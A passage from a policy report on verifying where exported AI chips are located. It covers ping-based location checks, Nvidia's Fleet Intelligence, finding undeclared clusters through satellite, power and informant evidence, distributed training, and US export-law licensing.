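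Video inspection is cheaper, but Avellar (2026) warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that owners could stage the footage or generate it with AI. Avellar would reserve physical visits for high-risk exports and use signals from the chips to decide where else to send inspectors. Only machines that are switched on send these signals, so servers supposedly stored in a warehouse, as in the Super Micro case, would still need a visit.

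## Verifying a chip's location over the network

Ping-based location verification narrows down where a chip can be by timing its signed reply to a challenge from a server on the internet. The server can challenge every connected chip in a data center and repeat this the next day with almost no extra work, whereas an inspector can test a few dozen machines in a day. The method suits chips that are running and online, but it can't locate chips while they are on a truck.

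Having each chip report its GPS position would be simpler than timing signals, but GPS signals are too weak to be reliable inside data centers, and equipment costing as little as $200 can fake them, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Internet addresses are no better, since Bitcoin miners have probably used foreign proxy servers to disguise their locations. Timing is harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light, but it is much less precise. IAPS estimates that it is accurate to roughly 10 to 1,000 km, compared with 3 to 100 meters for GPS.

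### How the timing works

The monitor sets up trusted servers, often called landmarks, at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a random number to sign, as an inspector does for on-site attestation. It measures the time between sending the number and receiving the signed reply, then checks the signature.

A valid signature shows that the reply came from something holding that chip's key, and the elapsed time sets a maximum on how far away it could be. Forwarding the number to a chip in another country could fool an inspector on site, but it doesn't work against a landmark because the detour adds to the elapsed time.

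The greatest possible distance d between the landmark and the chip is

d ≤ v·t/2

where t is the round-trip time and v is the fastest speed at which the signal could travel. The division by two is needed because the signal goes out and back.

Suppose an owner declares that a chip is near Singapore, and a landmark there gets a reply from it in 5 milliseconds (ms). Light in a vacuum covers 300 km per millisecond, so a 5 ms round trip means the chip is at most 750 km away. It can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 25 ms.

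| Chip's true location | Distance from Singapore | Fastest reply at light speed | Fastest reply through ordinary fiber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| Southern Hainan | 2,000 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |
| Hong Kong | 2,600 km | 17 ms | 26 ms |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 25 ms | 38 ms |
| Beijing | 4,500 km | 30 ms | 45 ms |

The last column uses two-thirds of the speed of light, which is about how fast a ping travels over the internet, according to an engineer at the chip-security firm Rambus quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. At that speed, a 5 ms reply would put the chip within 500 km. A cautious monitor should still use the speed of light in a vacuum, because a cheater could build a radio link, and radio waves travel through air at almost that speed. IAPS also warns about dark fiber, private lines that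 avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. A monitor who sets the limit by typical internet delays could mistake a distant chip on such a line for a near one.

The measured time also includes the time the chip spends signing. Each millisecond adds 150 km to the calculated distance, so if signing took 10 ms and the network 5 ms, the limit would be 2,250 km and would no longer exclude Hainan. The monitor can subtract only the time the fastest possible signature takes, because subtracting more would make a chip that signs quickly look closer than it is.

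A circle of 750 km around Singapore also includes Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra, so an owner could truck a cluster from Singapore to Malaysia without failing the test. An export-control officer might accept that, since the main concern is China, but it would not satisfy a treaty inspector who needs to know which building holds the chips. Verification is harder near a restricted border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 0.9 ms to show that a chip was still in Vietnam.

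### Delays and multiple landmarks

An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but nobody can make the reply arrive sooner than the distance allows. If the monitor times replies from near Singapore, a chip in Shanghai therefore can't appear to be in Singapore. Ordinary congestion also slows replies, so the monitor should send many challenges and keep the fastest reply. One reply in 5 ms is enough to limit how far away the chip can be, even if the other 99 took 50 ms.

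Using more landmarks narrows the area where a chip could be. If a chip's owner declares that it is in Kuala Lumpur, and landmarks in Singapore and Penang, each about 300 km from there, both get a reply from the chip in 3.5 ms, the chip must be within 525 km of each landmark. Singapore and Penang are almost 600 km apart, so the two replies together rule out both cities. Either reply alone would rule out only one of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a system with a dozen or more landmarks. Additional landmarks also help when one is offline or has a poor connection.

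The monitor should be careful about estimating an exact position from these delays. The software has to treat a slow reply as coming from far away, so an owner could shift the estimate by delaying the replies to only some landmarks. The circles are safer because a deliberate delay only makes them bigger.

In some designs, the chip itself measures how quickly servers answer. The Rambus engineer points out that an owner could then put fake servers in the same private data center, and the chip would measure a short delay to what seemed to be a Google server. Requiring the servers to sign their messages solves this. The problem also doesn't arise if a trusted landmark measures the delay instead of the chip.

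### Protecting the key

Location verification depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If an owner managed to copy the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could sign the landmark's challenges within 5 ms, and the chip would pass every check while training models in Shanghai.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might be able to extract these keys. Smugglers have physical access and plenty of time. But as long as every chip has its own key, they would have to repeat the extraction for each chip, and 10,000 extractions would be a demanding project for anyone but a government. A flaw that let software read the keys would be far more serious, because a smuggler could then copy thousands of them with little effort.

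Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a key. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A monitor would need to know how often the method confuses two chips among hundreds of thousands, and whether a fast computer could imitate a chip's fingerprint.

A researcher at the University of Florida suggests having neighboring machines check on one another, Semiconductor Engineering reports. If someone removed one server, the others would detect its absence. This could expose the theft of a few servers without revealing where the data center is. It would do little to detect an owner moving the whole cluster, because the machines would stay together.

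### The H100 demonstration and the cost

Developers have demonstrated ping-based verification on Nvidia's H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The demonstration needed no new chip, and its landmark servers ran on Google's ordinary cloud service. Running a verification service for millions of chips is harder, because many are behind firewalls and some owners want to cheat.

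IAPS estimated that a purely software-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites a much higher IAPS estimate of $2.5–12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each. At that price, $1 million would pay for only eight servers for five years. Eight might be enough to show that chips in a few countries are not in China, but not to locate chips worldwide. Renting capacity from cloud companies, as the demonstration did, could also reduce the cost.

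Even the highest figure, $12.5 million, is small compared with the value of the hardware. It would buy about 370 H100s at their release price. Inspecting the chips outside the US and China would cost a similar amount, $9 million a year at Grunewald's rate, but inspectors would see only a sample of the chips a few times a year, while the landmarks could challenge every running chip daily.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most thorough comparison of the two methods in September 2026. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three researchers. The researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software, GPS and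 methods based on nearby networks failed on security, and some also failed on other criteria.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is a strong result, but it depends on the simulation's assumptions about smugglers, and Feldgoise says that pings have "serious limitations." CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a few physical inspections.

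### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a free tool, Fleet Intelligence, that does some of this. In December 2025, Nvidia was developing software that customers could install to monitor their chips and that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell chips, which have better attestation features, and was looking for ways to support older ones.

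Nvidia's software records power use, temperature, hardware condition, system settings and network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese summary of a report by The Register. Most of these measurements have nothing to do with location. A certificate built into each chip signs the data, and the software sends them to Nvidia. Converge Digest adds that the software tracks how busy the chips are and produces inventory reports. Data center operators have good reason to want this information, because it helps them find overheating or faulty chips before a training run crashes.

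If software on the owner's machine measures the delay, a dishonest owner may be able to falsify the measurement before the chip signs it. The signature would prove which chip signed the number, but not that the number is correct. Cheating would be much harder if Nvidia's own servers timed the challenge.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies to "some" of these companies and that the results will be available for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

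The tool monitors more than 100,000 chips so far, or about 0.5% of the world's AI chips. The new requirement should raise that share, and neoclouds are a sensible place to start. If Megaspeed, a neocloud, had been running the software, Nvidia could have seen much earlier how many of Megaspeed's chips were not responding. But the announcement does not cover other kinds of buyers, or companies that get Nvidia servers from a reseller and never contact Nvidia. A company with smuggled servers will not install the software.

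Honest buyers may readily accept location verification. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy chips. He worried more about the extra paperwork in the new export rules.

### What silence means

A chip that is switched off, in storage or in transit can't answer a challenge. This is the method's main limit for tracking clusters that move, because the chips don't respond at any point during the journey. Smugglers also have no reason to let a chip answer after it arrives. They can keep it off the internet or block its replies, and a training cluster can work without an outside connection.

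The usual sign of diversion would therefore be a chip that stops responding to pings, or never starts, rather than one that responds from Shanghai. Avellar also notes that pings reveal little while chips are being shipped or warehoused, which is when most of the alleged smuggling took place. A buyer like the one in the Super Micro case could explain the lack of response by saying the servers were still in boxes.

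The remedy is to limit how long a chip can go without responding. An exporter could require each chip to respond from its declared site within, say, 90 days of delivery, and require the owner to explain any later gap of more than a few days. An owner waiting for a power connection could ask for more time, and an inspector could check that the chips are still in their boxes.

| What the monitor sees | Innocent explanation | Possible cheating | Sensible response |
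|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, valid reply | the chip is where it should be | someone has copied the key | occasional spot checks |
| Replies become slower | congestion or a new network route | the chip has moved | challenges from more landmarks |
| A few chips fall silent | failures and repairs | theft of a few at a time | ask for the dead chips |
| A whole hall falls silent | power cut, maintenance or an approved move | the cluster is leaving | call at once, then visit |
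| No first reply after delivery | storage or a delayed building | diversion on the way | set a deadline, then visit |

If a whole cluster stops answering location challenges, that can be a useful warning. A hurried move of 10,000 chips takes one to two weeks, so a monitor that sends daily challenges would notice the missing responses several days before the whole cluster could run elsewhere. This helps only if someone can act quickly, since a cargo plane can carry hundreds of servers out of the country within hours.

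An owner could make a shutdown less suspicious by announcing maintenance beforehand. Two weeks of planned work would be long enough to hide most of a hurried move. The monitor could respond by requiring an operator to shut down only one part of a large site at a time, or by sending an inspector whenever a long shutdown begins.

### Broken chips and stolen chips

Chips also stop responding because they break. If 9% of chips failed each year, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 9,000 a year, or about 25 a day. The 9% is an assumption, and the true rate will vary with the type of chip, its age and how heavily it is used. At 3%, the fleet would lose about eight a day, and at 1% about three.

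Inspecting every failure in person would be too expensive. At $3,000 a visit, 9,000 visits a year would cost $27 million for a fleet of only 100,000 chips, so the monitor has to look for patterns instead. The 74 servers that allegedly reached China from Taiwan would hold 592 chips if each had eight, which is about 24 days' worth of failures across the whole fleet. If that many chips at one site stopped responding on the same afternoon and never resumed, random breakdowns would be very unlikely to explain it.

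Smaller groups of silent chips are harder to judge because a single fault can affect several chips. A broken power supply can silence all eight chips in a server, and a faulty network switch can silence many servers at once. These chips should come back online after a repair, so how long they stay silent is more informative than how many there are.

An owner could gradually remove working chips and report them as broken. Chance alone would make the yearly number of failures vary by only about 190 chips either way, so a monitor that knew the true failure rate could notice a larger excess. But if the monitor can't tell whether the normal rate is 8% or 9%, the owner could hide the removal of 1,000 chips a year, enough to fill 125 servers.

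The simplest defense is to require owners to return failed chips to the manufacturer or keep them for the next inspection. The serial numbers would have to match those of the chips that had stopped responding. Many owners will want to return failed chips anyway while they are under warranty. The inspector would still have to confirm that a failed chip was the one identified on its label, which is difficult when it no longer powers up.

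### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require companies to verify where exported AI chips are. The association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia was more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster recalled that the company's reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this."

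Foster also said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. As a sponsor of the bill, he has an interest in making it look practical. His account is still believable because it fits what Nvidia has done. Eighteen days after MIT Technology Review published his account, Nvidia announced that it would require some of its customers to use a tool that verifies location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop."

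Google already tracks the location of AI chips across its own data centers, according to two sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. This is easier than verifying the location of chips whose owner may want to hide them, since Google owns both the chips and the buildings. Critics of the bill's 180-day deadline say that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. But James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would therefore only need to issue a firmware update, and one IAPS estimate is that the work could take as little as six months.

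Cost is a stronger objection to location tracking on cheap chips than on expensive ones. Semiconductor Engineering reports that a 2020 study by Infineon, a German chipmaker, found that building location tracking into its products would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. An extra $3 would be negligible on a processor that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

The industry's objection about scale is harder to answer. Its associations want the technology proven in a worldwide deployment before Congress requires it. The Action Fund replies that this is circular, because no one can prove the technology at that scale without first deploying it. Starting with new chips in a few high-risk countries would be a reasonable way around this problem, and Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds is close to such a trial.

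Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American cloud company, or it might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping cannot reveal who is renting a chip, which is a reason to check customers as well, but it could still help a monitor tell whether a cluster has left Singapore.

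### The dispute over security

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the bill would make American chips less secure. Hackers who found a flaw in the verification system might use it to locate or disable sensitive government or military chips. The Center compares the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it the following year, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

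The comparison to the Clipper chip fits a remote off switch better than a ping. The Clipper chip gave outsiders access to the contents of messages, whereas a chip that answers a ping only signs a random number. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that verification doesn't really add a new way to attack a chip, but that a system for shutting chips down remotely could. A badly written firmware update could still introduce a flaw, so outsiders should be able to examine the code.

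Leaked information is a bigger concern with Fleet Intelligence than with pings in general. A timed reply places a chip only within a circle hundreds of kilometers wide, and the owner has usually declared the site already. A rival could use Fleet Intelligence's records of power use and workload to work out how many chips a company has and when it starts a big training run. A monitor that needs only locations could leave those measurements out.

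Foreign customers may not trust such assurances. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Nvidia denies that its chips have any. Critics also fear that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, though in late 2025 Transformer judged Huawei far behind in quality and scale.

The fear that a location check could lead to an off switch has some basis. The current bill would not let anyone disable a diverted chip, but Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter one next year. That bill would require advanced processors to have a license to operate, and each would have to verify its license before going online. Such a system could stop some smuggled chips from working at all, instead of leaving the monitor to work out why they aren't responding. It would also be a far more attractive target for hackers, because anyone who gained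 control of the licenses might be able to shut down data centers around the world.

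## Finding clusters that nobody has declared

Inspections and location pings work only on hardware that someone has declared. A monitor has to find an undeclared cluster from outside, through its heat, its electricity use, its paperwork or the people who work there. All of these clues get weaker as clusters get smaller, so an agreement that covers smaller clusters is harder to monitor.

### How small a cluster matters

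An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If a training run uses 40% of that, 1,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month and 10²⁵ in about ten months. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so training with them could halve these times.

| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
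| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight treaty proposals, four of which limit the size of training runs. The strictest bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, another bans them above 10²⁵, and two set the limit at 10²⁷. A cheater with ten months would need about 100 H100s to break the strictest limit and 100,000 to break the loosest. Two of the proposals also limit a cluster's speed. One requires a license for clusters starting at 10¹⁷ operations per second (about 100 H100s) and bans those above 10¹⁹ (about 10,000 H100s). The other's limits are ten times as high.

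Some dangerous uses of AI need even less hardware. The strictest proposal limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations, which 1,000 H100s can perform in three days. Running a finished model can take less hardware than that, and Scher and Thiergart note that a laptop can run small models. If a small model were dangerous and its files were freely available, finding large clusters would do little to stop people from using it.

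### Better algorithms

The cluster needed to train a model of a given ability shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart use a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024 and just over 100 in 2026. They add that progress could speed up if AI takes over more of the research, and that developers can use a better training method in their next run.

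How small a cluster monitors must look for also depends on the purpose of the agreement. They can concentrate on the biggest clusters if the aim is only to stop anyone from overtaking the leaders, because more computing power still produces better models. But if the aim is to keep a particular ability out of reach, they must look for smaller and smaller clusters each year.

### Training across several sites

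Chips in an ordinary training run exchange results constantly, so they need a fast shared network. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. The newsletter Import AI (2025) described a Google DeepMind method that lets such training use bandwidth about 100 times more efficiently. The newsletter also pointed out that much AI policy assumes watching large data centers is enough.

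*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) tests that assumption with a computer model. In the model, a developer could exceed every limit now in law or proposed while using only sites too small to require registration under any of the proposals. Splitting a training run of 10²⁵ operations across sites linked by home-speed internet would cost about three times as much as using one cluster. That would deter most companies but probably not a government determined to cheat.

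The prediction goes well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The largest published run of this type that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the strictest treaty limit. The model's efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies, but some of its scenarios use up to 250 times as many. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact numbers very uncertain above 10²⁶. Secret runs of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations across many sites therefore look plausible, but a run of 10²⁶ is much more speculative.

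Companies have their own reason to improve these methods, because a single site can run out of power. One 2025 study that Rahman cites describes linking 23 large data centers with 4,800 km of fiber. Treaty violators could use techniques that others developed openly.

Splitting a cluster across several sites makes each one harder to see from above, but it also makes some of the monitor's work easier. The owner needs more chips to make up for the lost efficiency, and more leases, deliveries and technicians, so there are more sellers and employees who might reveal the operation.

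### Satellite and infrared images

Analysts can find a cluster in satellite images mainly by its outdoor cooling equipment. A 10 MW cluster typically has cooling towers or a large chiller plant, but its building needs only about 2,000 square meters, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. So much cooling equipment is unusual for a building that small. In the US, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

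At 3%, a million small buildings would include 30,000 with a cooling tower, and nearly all of those would have nothing to do with AI. Few would have enough towers to cool a 10 MW load, but an analyst would still need other evidence to tell a cluster from a small factory.

The chiller of a 1 MW cluster looks like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a 0.1 MW cluster in a container has nothing distinctive outside. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they can also photograph only the outside of the building, and a government can close its airspace to them.

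In 2025, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that identifies data centers in images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are very little evidence about small sites, since a program that finds half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

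The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites were in the sample. The true miss rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence) if there were ten, but only about 3% if there were 100. They also do not give a false-alarm rate, and a program that wrongly flagged 1% of buildings would produce 10,000 false leads in a search of a million. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip detection limit is based on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

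Infrared images can show whether the equipment is running. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), which sells such images, released one of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. It shows heat from the mine's cooling systems and substations. Each pixel is 3.5 meters across, so a 2,000-square-meter building would fill about 160 pixels. The Landsat-8 satellite's thermal images have 100-meter pixels, so the same building would cover a fifth of one.

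A bitcoin mine and an AI cluster that draw the same power give off the same amount of heat, so an analyst can't use an infrared image to tell them apart. Infrared images would be more useful for checking a building that is supposed to be idle, such as a closed factory or a hall whose owner says the chips are switched off.

### Electricity records

A data center uses about as much power at night as during the day, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night, so a utility could search its records for large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the results would also include cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories. With a threshold of 10 MW, the list might be short enough to check. At 1 MW it would include big hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, and at 0.1 MW there would be far too many customers to investigate.

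The minimum load used in the search should be lower than the capacity of the cluster the monitor is looking for. Large AI data centers use 60–80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, so a 10 MW site might appear in the records as a 6 to 8 MW load.

Electricity records have two other weaknesses. They are useful only if the utility shares them, and a government that is hiding a cluster can tell it not to. The owner can also generate power on site, although the fuel deliveries or gas pipeline would then be a clue.

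Combining two methods should find more clusters than using either alone. If satellite images missed 20% of clusters and electricity records missed 30%, and the misses were unrelated, 6% would escape both. But an owner who wants to hide a cluster will try to hide it from both, so the share that escapes both would probably be higher.

### What open sources have found

Epoch AI's search for large AI data centers is the best public demonstration of what outsiders can find. Its researchers get leads from news, satellite images and earlier projects, then look for building permits and company documents. Epoch AI says they had mapped 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment by late November 2026. That is an average of 157 megawatts per site, about 16 times the size at which Clymer's program began to fail.

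Most of these owners are not trying to hide, and some post information that helps analysts. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an example in which Epoch AI's analysts saw that a site's gas turbines appeared to be connected. They combined this with Elon Musk's posts to conclude that 110,000 GB200 chips were running there. Someone hiding a cluster would not post about it, so analysts would have to rely more on the cooling equipment, and estimates based on that can be off by a factor of two.

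Koopmanschap and Barten credit Epoch AI with locating 15% of AI chips, but the figure was originally a share of computing power. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 US sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The database has since grown to cover an estimated 46%. Neither figure measures how likely Epoch AI would be to find a hidden cluster, because its researchers looked for the biggest sites first and may not have reached many of the others.

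The search now extends to China. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest for AI. Epoch AI estimated that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Memphis. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger would have nearly 80,000. That is more than enough to break the strictest treaty limits, but satellites can find a site this size if nobody disguises it.

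Epoch AI has had more success in tracing owners, linking 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that these links are statistical estimates based on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports, so they can't show where an individual chip is. The estimates count a chip as delivered when it reaches the seller's immediate customer, which can be weeks or months before it starts running in a data center. Smuggled chips are estimated separately.

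Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership data to put an upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. They expect researchers could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million H100s would have nearly as much computing power as Colossus 2, the biggest AI data center in the world. The limit therefore rules out very little, and a monitor would need much better records to exclude a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips.

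### Informants

A technician can tell a monitor which chips are inside a building and what they are doing, which satellite images cannot show. Baker and colleagues therefore treat whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six main layers of verification, and satellite images and public records as useful but less robust supplements.

The chance that someone reports an undeclared cluster depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of 30 insiders has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 26%. With 300 insiders, it is 95%. These percentages are illustrative and assume that insiders decide independently. In a country where informants risk prison, the chance per person might be 0.1%, and the chance of at least one report from 300 insiders would fall to 26%.

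This is one reason why spreading a cluster over many sites could backfire. Rahman expects such an operation to need a much larger workforce than a single data center and rates several ways to catch one:

| Measure | Against a private group | Against a government | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower program | high | low | very low |
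| Short-notice inspections | medium | medium | low |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | high | low | extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | very low | very low | medium |

The ratings are one researcher's judgment, but the low score for traffic monitoring makes sense. Most internet traffic is encrypted, the newer training methods need little bandwidth, and traffic within a single cluster never reaches the internet.

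Rewards could make informants more willing to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips, and Rahman suggests a similar program for secret training runs. Investigators could also look for buyers who split a large chip order into many small ones, much as banks look for customers who split deposits to avoid reporting rules. An inspector who found one site in a network might discover where the others were. Inspectors should visit all suspected sites at once, because some training methods can continue after losing a site.

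### Detection at four cluster sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten assess all of these methods together for clusters of four sizes. They conclude that outsiders can find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owner does not disguise them, and that smaller clusters are much harder to detect.

| H100-equivalents | What might give it away | Without concealment | With concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
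| 100,000 | 100 MW of cooling and power equipment, many staff | likely to be found | hard to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | cooling towers on a small building, steady 10 MW load | mostly detectable | could stay hidden |
| 1,000 | ordinary chillers, 1 MW load | easy to miss | would probably stay hidden |
| 100 | almost nothing outside | physical searches fail | physical searches fail |

The right-hand column is the least certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that active concealment needs more research and that much depends on what intelligence agencies can do, which is mostly secret. The bottom two rows are a serious problem for the strictest proposals, because 1,000 H100s can reach those proposals' limit in a month.

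### Under water and underground

A cluster on the seabed would have no visible cooling towers, but it would be difficult to build and run. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 150–200 MW. They think a government could supply the power and seawater could carry away the heat. Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Nobody could reseat a loose connector or replace a failed part inside a sealed capsule, as technicians can on land, so the owner would need large reserves of spare equipment.

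A monitor would struggle to find such a cluster once it was running. In most coastal waters, the heat would disperse before it warmed the surface noticeably. An underwater microphone would have to be within about 5–20 km to pick up the hum of the transformers, and Teague and colleagues point out that ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce similar tones.

Construction would be much easier to notice. Only around 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a cluster would need. These ships carry tracking transponders, and radar satellites can spot one that has switched its transponder off. Few yards can build large pressure hulls, and those yards are well known. But a cable laid before an agreement took effect, or as part of an ordinary offshore project, might not attract attention.

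Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff look normal. Seismic sensors could detect vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but they must be near the site, so a monitor can use them to help confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

### Tracking chips or data centers

Since small clusters are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart argue that an international monitor should put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. They think a government with the chips could hide several sites of 5,000 H100s, each drawing only as much power as 5,500 American homes.

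They also argue that buildings are a poor proxy for what an agreement would regulate. In 2024, over 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI. Inspectors who visited every site above 5 MW would spend most of their time on irrelevant computers, some running classified government networks. The AI share has probably grown since, which weakens this point, but governments would still object to inspections of classified sites.

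Third, they argue that the supply chain is narrow. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips that matter, so a monitor could start counting the chips there.

The main drawback of tracking chips is that it begins too late for the millions already sold. A registry would depend on owners to declare those chips, which smugglers would not do. Hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents have probably reached China illegally, despite export controls meant to keep track of them. The problem would shrink over time if the monitor could follow every new chip. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the monitor would then need to search for hidden clusters only when the agreement began.

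Counting chips precisely enough would also be difficult. To rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips by counting alone, a monitor would have to account for 99.95% of the world's 20.2 million chips, and 99.995% to rule out a cluster of 1,000. Even a 1% annual failure rate would mean about 200,000 dead chips a year, far more than either cluster would contain.

The definition of an AI chip could also become a problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that people might one day pool gaming processors for a large training run. A registry of data center chips would miss these processors, but a search for unusual power use might find them if enough were in one place.

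A search for buildings is most valuable as an independent check, because a corrupt auditor or forged serial number can falsify a registry entry but can't change how much heat a building gives off. Data centers are also costly to conceal, as Brookings notes, and operators can't move a large one when an inspector gets close. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data center construction, but think watching data centers may be enough for domestic rules, where companies are less likely to cheat.

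The two methods work best when the chip count guides the search. If 100,000 chips are missing, a monitor should look first for new sites of around 100 MW, then for groups of smaller ones. If only 2,000 are missing, satellite images are unlikely to help, and investigators would do better to question the last known owner.

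## Restricting movement through export law

Monitoring can reveal that a cluster is moving, but stopping it requires legal power, some of which US export law provides. The law can require a license before chips cross a border, change hands or are put to a new use, even years after they left the factory. It is strongest before the first shipment and much weaker once the hardware is in a foreign data center.

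### Which movements need a license

BIS's export regulations cover exports, reexports and transfers within a country. An export takes goods out of the United States, and a reexport takes them from one foreign country to another, for example from Malaysia to China. A transfer within a country is a change in who uses the goods or what they use them for, whether or not the goods move. An owner in Johor who sells a cluster to the company next door has made a transfer even if the cluster stays where it is. If the owner instead moves the cluster to another hall in Malaysia and keeps using it for the same work, that is generally not a transfer, though a license may require the chips to stay at one address. A monitor therefore can't rely on export law to learn about every move.

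Many AI chips go from a TSMC factory in Taiwan to a server plant in Malaysia without entering the United States. They are still under US jurisdiction because the foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. Putting the chips in a foreign-built server doesn't change this. US law normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that resellers may not rely on this exemption if they have reason to know the chips will go to a prohibited use.

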